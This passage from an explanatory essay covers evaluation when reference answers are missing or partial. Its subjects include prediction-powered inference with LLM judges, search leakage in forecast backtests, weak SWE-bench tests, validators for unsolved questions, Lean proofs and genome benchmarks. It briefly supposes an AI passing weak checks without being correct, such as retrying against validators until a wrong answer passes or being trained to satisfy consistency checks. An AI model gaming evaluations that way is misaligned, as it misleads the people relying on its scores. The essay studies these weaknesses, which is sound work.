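Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that this estimate is right on average however poor the judge is, provided that the sample is random. The method treats the human labels as correct. Writing *n* for the number of outputs that only the judge grades, *m* for the number that people also grade, and *p* for the judge's pass rate,

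variance of the estimate = *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + (variance of judge's grade − human grade) ÷ *m*

With 10,000 outputs the first term is tiny, so grading a million would hardly help. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second term, which depends on how many outputs people grade and how often they disagree with the judge about individual outputs. The same 8-point gap can come from different rates of disagreement. For example, the judge might pass 12% of outputs that people fail, and fail 4% that people pass. These are the 95% margins of error for the example:

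| Outputs on which judge and people disagree | Basic PPI | Tuned PPI |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | ±2.8 points | ±2.7 points |
| 16% | ±3.9 points | ±3.6 points |
| 30% | ±5.4 points | ±4.3 points |

The 400 human grades alone would give 73%, with a margin of ±4.4 points. A judge that disagrees with people on 30% of outputs therefore makes the basic estimate worse than ignoring the judge. The tuned version avoids this by giving the judge a weight *λ* (lambda):

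estimate = humans' rate on the sample + *λ* × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting *λ* = 1 gives basic PPI, and setting *λ* = 0 leaves out the judge's grades. The best *λ* depends on how closely the judge's grades follow the human ones. At 16% disagreement, it is about 0.62, which gives an estimate of 73.6%.

Chen and colleagues tested these methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, used two LLM judges, and treated only 10% of the human votes as known. For some combinations of judge and models, the uncorrected 90% confidence intervals for Claude's win rate never contained the true value. Tuned PPI's intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average. A correction based on the judge's estimated sensitivity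 and specificity gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide.

Tuned PPI was clearly the better correction, but these judges agreed with people too rarely to add much information. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 human votes in the sample, and a standard interval based on those votes alone would have been about 25 points wide.

PPI also fails if people grade only the outputs that seem doubtful, because the judge's average error on those may differ from its average error on the rest. The evaluator would then have to weight each human grade according to the chance that its output was selected for review, as in the checker example.

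### Forecasts whose answers arrive later

The safest way to evaluate a forecaster is to collect forecasts, wait for the events and then score them. An evaluator can check immediately whether the forecasts contradict each other, but waiting for the events can take months or years. Many researchers instead use *backtesting*, where they ask an AI about events that have already happened and try to limit it to information from before a chosen date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways later information can leak in.

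Web searches can reveal the answers to past forecasting questions, even when the search engine is set to return only pages from before each question opened. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 393 questions. An LLM judge found at least one page that revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some pages had changed since their publication date. For a question about North Korean missile launches, one result was a 2016 article whose "related articles" section linked to news of a launch in December 2023.

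El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. On 93 questions, a model scored 0.24 with no search results, 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that strongly suggested or revealed the answer. Each of these questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, so the average effect would be smaller if questions without such pages were included. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that leaked search results didn't materially affect its system's score, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The effect of leaks therefore depends on the search tool and the questions, and evaluators have to measure it for each test.

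Filtering pages by their content also relies on correct dates. Ma and colleagues recorded the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix as resolving on 8 June and allowed pages dated up to 7 June. One model found a report from 7 June that named the top three drivers, and its forecasts were exactly right in all three trials.

An AI may also have learned the outcome in training. The usual check compares its scores on events before and after its *training cutoff*, the date when its training data end. If it did better on the earlier events, researchers suspect a leak. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) applied a version of this check to five leading models, using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so no outcome could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, because models have more information about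 the world close to their cutoff.

Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone give only worst-case bounds on the effect of leakage. If a model's average Brier score before the cutoff is 0.15, its score without leakage could be anywhere from 0.15 to 1. Narrowing that range takes outside information. Ordinary knowledge should fade gradually, so a sudden drop in performance exactly at a known cutoff suggests a leak. Researchers can also use a second model that can't have seen the answers to estimate how much performance would have changed without a leak. With these methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models that had looked suspicious on the simple check, though they could have missed small leaks.

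Even a vague leak can improve a score considerably. Suppose that, without the leak, a model would give a 40% chance to an event that then happened, for a squared error of 0.36. If partial recall of a news story raises the forecast to 70%, the error falls to 0.09.

Time also affects which questions have answers. Suppose a perfect forecaster gives each of 1,000 unrelated events a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2030. By the end of 2026, 120 have happened, and the other 880 questions are still open. An evaluator who scores only the resolved questions will find that every event given a 30% chance happened. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, found this effect in 2,018 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Only 35 of these had been scheduled to resolve after Lehmann collected the data. Including them raised the frequency of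 events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points.

Early resolution can also give away the answer. Paleka and colleagues found the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a set of questions that had all resolved by January 2024. An AI with information about how the set was chosen can infer that the answer is yes, because a "no" would not be certain until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset and 10% in another had this flaw.

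Keeping only questions whose scheduled date has passed remedies both problems, but it leaves long-range forecasts unscored for years. In 2008, for example, the US Geological Survey published earthquake probabilities for California over the next 30 years, which nobody can fully score until 2038. Lehmann recommends asking forecasters for a probability for each year instead, so that evaluators can score the years that have passed.

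### Documents that nobody judged

Search engines are hard to evaluate because nobody can read every document in a large collection. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), an overview of a search competition on COVID-19 research, explains that relevant documents are usually so rare that a random sample small enough for people to judge would probably contain none. Organisers therefore use *pooling*, in which people judge only the top results from many search systems. Most scoring methods then count every unjudged document as irrelevant.

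This is unfair to a new system that finds good documents the older ones missed. Suppose it returns ten documents, of which people have judged five relevant and one irrelevant, and nobody has judged the other four. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) lists three ways to handle the gap:

- Count unjudged documents as irrelevant, which gives 5 out of 10, or 50%.
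- Leave them out, which gives 5 out of 6, or 83%.
- Report the full range, from 50% to 90%.

An older system that returned ten judged documents, six of them relevant, would score higher than the new one under the first rule and lower under the second. The comparison would be undecided under the third.

Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, measured the effect with 11 search systems on four datasets. For each family of systems, they removed the documents that only that family had found and counted them as irrelevant. This reversed the order of 19 pairs of systems in total, though none on one of the datasets. The largest penalty was 0.055 on a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1.

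One solution is to have an LLM judge every document that any system returns. For a new system, the LLM judges only the documents that no earlier system returned. In tests, about two thirds of the judgments could be reused, and the LLM's labels ranked pairs of systems in the same order as published human labels 78% to 91% of the time, depending on the dataset. Some disagreements may come from gaps in the human labels, since two of the datasets had only about one relevant document marked per question. The scores were less reliable than the order. Compared with the human labels, the LLM's labels raised the average ranking score by up to 51% and lowered recall by 17% to 39%.

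An LLM can also fill gaps in an existing set of human judgments. In *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*, Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (2024) tested this by deleting judgments of relevant documents and having an LLM replace them. With only 10% of those judgments left, the ranking of systems closely matched the original (Kendall's τ of 0.87 and 0.92 for two LLMs). However, they chose the deletions at random, whereas real gaps are concentrated in the results of systems unlike those whose results were pooled for judging.

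Evaluators can check for such errors by having people grade a random sample of the documents the LLM has labelled. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts PPI for this purpose. PPI needs adapting because people label single documents, while the score is for a whole list of results.

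## Checking only some properties of a correct answer

A partial reference can also cover every case but only part of each answer. The evaluator doesn't know the correct answer but knows some conditions it must meet, and checks whether the AI's answer meets them.

Suppose an AI multiplies 83 by 97. The product must end in 1, because 3 × 7 = 21, so an answer of 8,054 is wrong. An answer of 8,061 passes this check but is also wrong, because the product is 8,051. Ending in 1 is a *necessary condition*, which means that every correct answer meets it, but some wrong answers may meet it too. A *sufficient condition* is one that only correct answers meet, so meeting it proves an answer correct. Some conditions are both. If the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, the evaluator can tell whether the AI's answer is correct by multiplying its two numbers together.

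| Check | An answer that passes is | An answer that fails is |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit of a product | Right or wrong | Wrong |
| Software repair identical to the developers' correct one | Right | Right or wrong |
| Product of two proposed factors | Right | Wrong |

An evaluator who treats every answer that passes a necessary check as correct is making the transfer assumption that few wrong answers pass. Whether this is true depends on the AI's mistakes. If the correct answer ends in 1, only a tenth of randomly picked numbers would pass a last-digit check, but an AI that only gets the tens digit or higher digits wrong would pass every time.

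### Two runs that must agree

In software engineering, a *test oracle* is a method of deciding whether a program's output is right, and the *test oracle problem* is the lack of a practical one. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route through a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that no shorter route exists. The paper proposes running the program again on a related input and checking whether the two outputs are related as they should be. For instance, if every road is two-way, the shortest distance from A to C must equal the shortest distance from C to A.

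One of their faulty programs works outwards from the starting town, always visiting the nearest unvisited town next. It should keep the shorter of the old and new routes to each remaining town, but it always keeps the new one. Here is what it reports for two invented networks of three towns:

| Roads (km) | A to C | C to A | Correct distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B 1, B–C 5, A–C 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
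| A–B 2, B–C 4, A–C 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

In the first network, the two results differ, so a tester who doesn't know the correct distance can still tell that at least one is wrong. In the second, the results agree but are both wrong. Another relation from the paper exposes this error. The reported route from A to C goes through B, so the distances from A to B and from B to C should add up to 6 km, but the program reports 2 km and 7 km.

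*Bug or not Bug?* (2023) notes that a program that violates none of its relations may still have faults, and that choosing the relations requires a deep understanding of the program and its subject. A badly chosen relation can also make a correct program look faulty. For example, a relation might require the distance from A to C to equal the distance from C to A, but these may differ on a map with one-way streets.

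An evaluator could test a tumour detector in the same way, by checking that it marks the same parts of the body when a scan is turned upside down, although a detector that never marks anything would also pass.

### Forecasts that must fit together

Forecasters can easily pass some consistency checks. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked language models logically related questions and checked whether the probabilities were logically consistent, so that they could evaluate forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes.

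The simplest of their ten checks is negation. The probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't must add up to 100%. If a forecaster gives them 50% and 60%, somebody could bet against both forecasts and make a profit whatever happens. One of the paper's measures of inconsistency is the largest profit that such a bettor can guarantee. Writing *p* for the probability given to the event and *q* for the probability given to its negation,

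inconsistency = −2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

This measure is zero when *p* + *q* = 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, the paper's threshold for failing. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by 10 points, but score about 0.057 because the measure is more sensitive near 0% and 100%. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on more than half of the questions.

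A forecaster who always says 50% passes this check and six of the other nine. It fails the remaining three, including one on conditional probabilities, which requires

P(A) × P(B if A happens) = P(A and B)

because 50% × 50% is 25%, and it gives 50% for "A and B". Adding more checks makes this kind of evasion harder, but a forecaster with a coherent and mistaken picture of the world would pass all ten.

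Consistency could still be a useful sign of accuracy. Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, inconsistency on the conditional check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score (where lower is better) on questions from forecasting sites, and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the less consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Some of the relationship may exist only because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. Adjusting one model's forecasts to make them more consistent did not reliably improve their accuracy. Training a model to pass the checks might therefore make them less useful as evidence of accuracy.

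### Code that passes its tests

Coding benchmarks also rely mainly on checks that can refute an answer but not confirm it. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An AI agent reads a problem's description and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs the project's own tests, which the agent hasn't seen. The developers wrote many of these tests to check their own fix, not to separate every correct patch from every incorrect one.

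In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for half of the problems. They used a language model to write tests for relevant code that the original tests never ran. The model also wrote incorrect patches that passed, then wrote new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of the 11,041 patches by 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. In one problem, the code had to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original tests tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

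An earlier study, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), compared patches from three tools with the developers' patches. Among the tools' patches that passed the tests, 29.6% behaved differently from the developers' patches. A difference isn't always an error, but manual inspection found that 28.6% of the differing patches were certainly wrong, or about 8% of all those that passed. This is lower than the figure in *SWE-ABS*, but the two studies covered different agents and used different methods.

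Passing a test is a necessary condition for correctness only if every correct patch passes it, and some tests reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One problem's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working patch that used another name would fail. The flawed problems were about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%, and the audit didn't cover the 362 problems outside its sample.

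OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have overly strict tests, which lower scores, and others have tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which raise them. Readers can't tell from the overall score which effect is larger for a particular model.

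A working patch can still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the software. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing who had written them. They accepted only 68% of a comparison set of human patches that the projects had adopted, so METR divided all acceptance rates by that figure. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some rejected patches had errors that the tests missed, either failing to fix the problem or breaking other code, while others worked but were too badly written to adopt. The agents had a single attempt and no feedback, unlike most human developers.

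### What more testing can settle

Because tests can only refute patches, some comparisons between AI systems stay unresolved however many tests an evaluator runs. Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, shows this with a small example. Systems A and B each propose one patch for each of three bugs:

| Bug | System A's patch | System B's patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same patch as B | Same patch as A |
| 2 | Passed all tests, not reviewed | Failed a test |
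| 3 | Failed a test | Passed all tests, not reviewed |

A's success rate minus B's is (*a* − *b*) ÷ 3, where *a* is 1 if A's unreviewed patch is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and *b* is defined the same way for B's. The difference is therefore −33, 0 or +33 percentage points. If a new test shows that B's patch is wrong, the difference is either 0 or +33 points. If another test shows that A's patch is wrong too, A and B are tied. No test can show that A is better, because that requires evidence that A's patch is correct, such as a human review.

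Adding a fourth bug, for which A's patch is known to be correct and B's is known to be wrong, changes the difference to (1 + *a* − *b*) ÷ 4, which ranges from 0 to +50 points. If a test then shows that B's unreviewed patch is wrong, the lower end of the range rises to +25, so A scores higher than B whatever the value of *a*.

The general rule is to calculate the difference as if every unreviewed patch were wrong. If the difference is zero, further testing can't produce a winner. Nafis used 34.7 hours of computing time on tests that could not settle one such comparison. Rerunning the developers' fix then settled it in 0.8 hours.

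Recorded failures can also be wrong. Language models sometimes reproduce the developers' fix exactly, and such a copy should pass. On bugs where two models had both produced copies, one archive recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failures but only 2.5% of the other model's. An evaluator who trusted these records would have underestimated GPT-4 much more than the other model.

### Screening answers to unsolved questions

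Some questions have neither a known answer nor a set of tests. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 500 such questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They started with about 3 million unanswered questions and used rules on age, views and votes to reduce these to 33,916. Language models then removed questions that seemed unclear, too easy or impossible to answer objectively. Human reviewers chose the final 500 from the remaining 7,685. Most are about science or mathematics, but some ask about history or try to identify a half-remembered novel.

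To screen the answers, Nie and colleagues built *validators*, which are language models that look for faults without an answer key. The main version has three stages:

1. The validator reads an answer, infers what question it would fit, and compares this with the real question.
2. It looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors.
3. It judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

Each stage runs its check three times, and an answer has to pass every time. A good answer must match the question and contain no errors. But a language model judges both, so even a failure doesn't prove that the answer is wrong.

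The researchers tested their validators on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult benchmark with known answers. The most precise validator required two models to agree. Its accuracy was 85.4%, its precision was 40% and its recall was 24.6%. These percentages correspond to 65 correct answers among the 500:

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Validator passed | 16 | 24 |
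| Validator rejected | 49 | 411 |

A validator that rejected everything would have been 87% accurate. The validator above is more useful because it raised the share of correct answers from 13% in the whole set to 40% among those that passed. This reduces the work for human reviewers, but it also discards three quarters of the correct answers.

Validators did not rank models reliably. When six validators of varying strength ranked five models, four of the five came first under at least one validator. Only the strongest validator gave the same ranking as the answer key.

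OpenAI's o3-pro, the best model at the time, passed validation on 75 of the 500 unsolved questions, or 15%. Across all the models tested, 144 questions had at least one answer that passed. People managed to check answers to 91 of these questions and found correct ones for 10. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist, and the validator could not look up references.

Reviewers had checked 46 of the 75 o3-pro answers that passed the validator, and accepted 4. The checked answers were not a random sample, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. The share of correct answers is therefore probably higher among the 29 unchecked ones. Depending on how many of those are correct, o3-pro gave correct answers that passed the validator to between 0.8% and 6.6% of the 500 questions. Even the upper figure is well below the 15% pass rate, though this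 range excludes correct answers that the validator rejected.

By June 2026, the leaderboard on UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* listed nine models and still showed only 10 solved questions. GPT-5 had the highest validation rate, 17.6%, but no answers that people had verified as correct. The leaderboard doesn't show how many of GPT-5's answers anyone had reviewed, so it may have no verified answers because there were too few reviewers. The leaderboard also included none of the leading models of 2026, so it is poor evidence of what AI can now solve.

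### Problems whose solutions a program can check

The Open Problems set in *FrontierMath*, from the research group Epoch AI, includes only unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a fairly simple program can check. This avoids the need to grade written proofs, which Epoch AI considers too slow and error-prone for people to do. It also doesn't trust AI to grade advanced proofs. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, serious attempts to solve them must also have failed.

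An old problem shows how a solution can be hard to find but easy to check. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the 18th century that at least five positive fifth powers are needed to make another fifth power. One line of arithmetic refutes this:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone with a calculator can confirm a counterexample to Euler's sum of powers conjecture without knowing how it was found. One of Epoch AI's problems similarly asks for an example, in this case a curve with a particular rare property. But if Euler had been right, no example could have shown it, and mathematicians would have needed a proof covering every possible set of numbers. A benchmark that accepts only solutions a simple program can check will leave out many problems that require such a proof.

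Epoch AI sells access to the checking programs and lists OpenAI as the only buyer. Repeated attempts don't weaken this kind of check, because a solution is valid however many tries it took to find. But an AI that could retry against UQ's validators until it passed might find a wrong answer that they accept.

First Proof, a project by a group of mathematicians, tests written proofs instead. In February 2026, the organisers published a first batch of ten problems from their own research. They had already solved the problems but kept the proofs encrypted for a week, according to United Nations University's *Mathematicians Create New AI Math Test With Unpublished Problems*. Even a known proof doesn't work as an answer key, because a correct proof may use a completely different argument. Some solutions from the first batch were nearly impossible to check, according to Harvard Mathematics Department's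 *First Proof's Second Batch of Math Problems Test AI*.

For the second batch, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited human referees. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the referees graded each answer much as a journal would, as flawless, publishable with minor revisions, publishable with major revisions, or rejected. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported in June 2026 that the best model got six or seven of the ten problems basically right. With only ten problems, each additional correct proof raises the score by 10 percentage points.

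### Machine-checked proof

Proof assistants such as Lean can check a proof without referees. A person or an AI writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If the proof passes, the formal statement is proved. Failure doesn't show that the theorem is false, or even that the idea behind the proof is wrong, because a step may be missing.

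The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, illustrates why people still have something to check. The conjecture is that every input where the zeta function equals zero, except −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of ½.

Lean can check whether a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people have to confirm that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose somebody defined the zeta function only for inputs with a real part greater than 1, where it equals a simple infinite sum. The function is never zero there, so the claim that all its zeros have a real part of ½ would be true and easy to prove. Lean would accept the proof, even though it would not establish the Riemann hypothesis.

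Böving and Rute (2025) discuss tools that compare a long solution file with a short reference file containing the intended statement, so that people need to review only the definitions and statements in the short file. SafeVerify, for example, checks that the theorems in both files are the same, that the proofs are valid and that they use only permitted axioms.

This review is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians agree on what it means and can state it in a few lines. It is harder for a claim such as "this program is secure", because a program may provably meet a formal definition of security and still be vulnerable to an attack that the definition doesn't cover.

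## How reference answers are checked when nothing better exists

People can check a reference answer by comparing it with a better one. A hospital can compare its radiologists' readings with biopsies, for example. But biopsies miss some tumours, so they need checking too, perhaps against what surgeons find later. Each comparison assumes that the better reference is right, and eventually there is no better reference left. Anyone who relies on the last one needs some other reason to trust it.

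### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins described a circular form of this problem in *Changing Order* (1985), using a dispute about gravitational waves. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that large aluminium bars had picked up such waves from space. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. Physicists needed a working detector to learn whether there were any waves to find, but they couldn't tell whether a detector worked without already knowing that. Weber's supporters and critics could each blame the other side's results on faulty detectors. Collins called this the *experimenters' regress*. He concluded that experiments alone could not have settled the dispute, and that physicists ended it partly through persuasion and judgements about each other's competence.

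The historian and philosopher of physics Allan Franklin replied in the 1990s that the physicists had good reasons for rejecting Weber's result. Weber's critics had calibrated their detectors by putting pulses of known energy into the bars and checking that they showed up in the data. Their method of analysis found these pulses better than Weber's did. Weber accepted this but argued that real gravitational waves might have a different shape, which his own method would find more easily. The critics then tried Weber's method on their data and still found nothing. Weber's method could evidently also produce false matches, since he had reported matching signals in his own detector and another group's when a time-zone mix-up had left the two recordings four hours apart.

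Collins objected that calibration works only if the artificial pulse resembles the unknown signal. Any constructed reference relies on this transfer assumption, including the fake signals that LIGO staff later injected into their detectors. Calibration still leaves room for doubt, but much less than before, because a critic can no longer dismiss the detector outright. The critic has to propose a kind of wave that the detector would miss even though it finds the artificial pulses, and physicists can test that proposal with pulses of other shapes.

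### Standards that correct earlier standards

Calibration needs a known signal, and the first people to measure temperature had none. To test whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they would have needed to know the true temperature at each step, which they could only measure with a thermometer they already trusted. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang traces how scientists overcame this problem.

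People first judged temperature by touch. Early thermometers, which relied on the expansion of a liquid or trapped air, earned trust because they mostly agreed with what people felt. People then trusted the instruments over touch when the two disagreed. Lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in ice water and cool to a hand that has been in hot water, but a thermometer gives one reading, and it is easier to explain why the hands are wrong than why the thermometer would be.

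In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without knowing any true temperatures. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so Regnault preferred air. Like the consistency checks on forecasts, his test could rule out a type of thermometer but could not show that one was correct, since thermometers that agree may all be wrong in the same way.

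Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. Each new standard starts from the old one, keeps most of its results and corrects some of them. These corrections are justified when the new standard is more consistent, more precise or better at explaining the old one's mistakes. The process is not guaranteed to reach the truth, because every standard in the series could inherit an error from the one before.

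### Whether a human construction can be accurate

Högberg and colleagues argue that every ground truth is made by people and could have turned out differently. For example, the makers of MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digits, shrank its images from 128 × 128 pixels to 28 × 28 in the 1990s because computers were weak, and thousands of digit classifiers have worked only at that size. In another example, undocumented processing had made a public set of MRI scans artificially easy, and a model's performance fell by 47% on newly collected scans.

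Although people construct ground truths, one can still be more accurate than another if both answer the same question. Suppose the question is whether a crater formed at a certain spot on Mars during 2020. A catalogue made from monthly images will be correct more often than one made from an image every ten years. Other choices determine what the question is, and these don't make a ground truth more or less accurate. For example, the 14 terrain types for Mars are no more or less accurate than the five coarser classes, because the two sets answer different questions.

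Högberg and colleagues hope that seeing the alternatives will help people make "different, possibly better, choices", and they don't say that all ground truths are equally good. They reject the view that datasets are simply the best representations of natural facts, because other choices would have produced other datasets. This shows that a dataset was not inevitable, but it could still be more accurate than the alternatives. They also deny that more data could remove the dependence on human choices. They are probably right, but a reference can become more accurate while still depending on human choices.

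Their argument is most useful as a warning about reusing datasets. Accuracy is meaningless until someone specifies the question, and people who download a dataset years later often don't know what the question was. Högberg and colleagues recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results, as geneticists have done for the human genome.

### Two benchmarks for reading a genome

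Most human cells carry two versions of the genome, one from each parent, with about three billion DNA letters in each. Sequencing machines read fragments and make occasional mistakes. A program lines the fragments up against a standard human sequence, and another program, a *variant caller*, lists the places where the person's DNA differs from it. DeepVariant is a caller that converts the fragments at each suspicious position into an image and classifies it with a neural network. Evaluators usually score callers by

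F1 = 2 × correct calls ÷ (2 × correct calls + false calls + missed variants)

A caller that finds 3,996,000 of 4 million variants and adds 4,000 false ones has an F1 of 0.999.

Nobody can read a whole genome without error, so one source for the list of true variants is the Genome in a Bottle Consortium's consensus list, the corroborated reference described earlier. Hanssen, Gabernet and colleagues (2024), in *NCBench*, warn that such a consensus restricts the benchmark to regions where confidence is high, and therefore overestimates how well callers, the programs that identify variants, perform. Suppose 95% of variants are in regions where the sources agree, and a caller finds 99.9% of those but only 80% of the rest. It scores 99.9% on the benchmark but finds only 98.9% of all variants, so the share it misses is about eleven times what the benchmark measures.

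Another consensus list, the Platinum catalogue, covers a family of four grandparents, two parents and 11 children, and adds a check based on inheritance. Apart from rare new mutations, every variant in a child must also be in a parent, so a variant with an impossible pattern of inheritance is probably an error. The check would miss a mistake that affects the whole family consistently.

The *synthetic diploid* does not require variant callers to agree. It uses two cell lines from hydatidiform moles, abnormal pregnancies in which the cells typically carry two copies of one parent's chromosomes. Because the two copies are nearly identical, researchers have only one sequence to work out for each line. They mix the lines in equal parts to imitate a person whose two copies differ, and compare the lines' sequences to find the variants. Although the mixture is constructed, researchers still had to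 infer each line's sequence, so the list of variants can contain errors too.

Zhao, Agafonov and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy and efficiency of germline variant calling pipelines for human genome data*, scored DeepVariant and two other callers, GATK and DRAGEN, against both kinds of benchmark and against simulated data. DeepVariant needs another program to line up the fragments first, so they tried it with each of the other two. These combinations had the highest F1:

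| Reference | Single-letter changes | Short insertions and deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus, first set of reads | DRAGEN | DeepVariant after DRAGEN |
| Consensus, second set of reads | DeepVariant after DRAGEN | DeepVariant after DRAGEN |
| Synthetic diploid | DeepVariant after GATK | DRAGEN |
| Simulated | DRAGEN | DRAGEN |

The winner changed even between two sets of reads from the same person, and most of the scores for single-letter changes were very close, so the table is weak evidence of which caller is best. GATK with its standard filter did poorly on both real benchmarks, which is a more reliable result because it doesn't depend on one list of variants. Zhao and colleagues also gave one of their simulated genomes the variants listed for the synthetic diploid. DRAGEN came first for single-letter changes on the simulated reads, while DeepVariant came first on the real reads from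 the synthetic diploid. This may be because the simulated reads lacked some difficulty present in the real ones, or because the list, which is correct by definition for the simulated genome, was only inferred for the physical sample and is wrong in places.

### A complete genome as the reference

By 2026 the best variant callers had F1 scores close to 0.999 on the consensus benchmarks. But the widely used benchmark for HG002, the code name for a man whose parents have also had their DNA sequenced, left out both sex chromosomes and 12% of the DNA in the other chromosomes. Hansen, Dwarshuis and colleagues (2026), in *A complete diploid human genome benchmark for personalized genomics*, replaced the list of variants with the sequence of all 46 of his chromosomes, complete except for gaps inside some highly repetitive stretches called ribosomal DNA arrays.

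A full sequence can include regions that no list of differences could describe. For example, HG002's maternal chromosome 16 has an insertion containing a copy of the gene *DUSP22*. The insertion is missing from the paternal chromosome and from the standard sequence, so fragments from it have no correct position in the standard sequence to align to. The earlier benchmarks for HG002 left the region out.

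The team assembled a first draft from two technologies that read long fragments, and used the parents' DNA to work out which version each piece belonged to. They corrected the draft in three rounds, making 38,037 small changes and replacing 210 longer stretches. Because checking every proposed correction by hand would have taken too long, volunteers in the first two rounds examined random examples from the large batches, and the team applied a whole batch if more than half of its examples were right. This rule improves the sequence on average but can add errors. If 600 of 1,000 corrections are right, applying them all fixes 600 errors and may introduce up to 400.

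To track progress, the team checked whether each 31-letter string in the assembly occurred in the original reads. A string that never occurs there probably contains an error. By this measure, the error rate fell from about one in two million letters to one in eight million. The measure can't detect some errors, such as a repeat with too many copies, because every short string in it is genuine. It can also miss errors that appear in both the reads and the assembly. Hansen and colleagues applied it to three older assemblies made with PacBio reads, using a collection of strings that came partly from PacBio reads. They got error rates 6 to 15 times lower than a comparison with the new benchmark gave. They think this is partly because the same PacBio errors appeared in both the assemblies and the strings, and partly because the measure doesn't count missing sequence as an error.

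A failed check did not always mean that the assembly was wrong. The comparison with the parents' DNA suggested that large blocks of HG002's antibody genes had been placed in the wrong parent's version. But HG002's DNA came from a line of immune cells, which cut and rejoin these genes as they mature. The team compared this DNA with reads from the same man's stem cells, which did not come from that cell line, and confirmed that the rearrangement was real. They then checked those genes by hand, without using the parents' DNA.

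Finally, the team marked 3,172 regions as doubtful and excluded them from scoring. They make up 0.65% of the sequence and are mostly ribosomal DNA. Some of the marks came from DeepVariant and a related program, DeepTrio, which is slightly circular because the benchmark will be used to score DeepVariant. If a DeepVariant error led to a mark, excluding the region hides that error. Regions marked this way cover only about 0.01% of the genome, so the effect on DeepVariant's score should be small.

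### When the old and new benchmarks disagree

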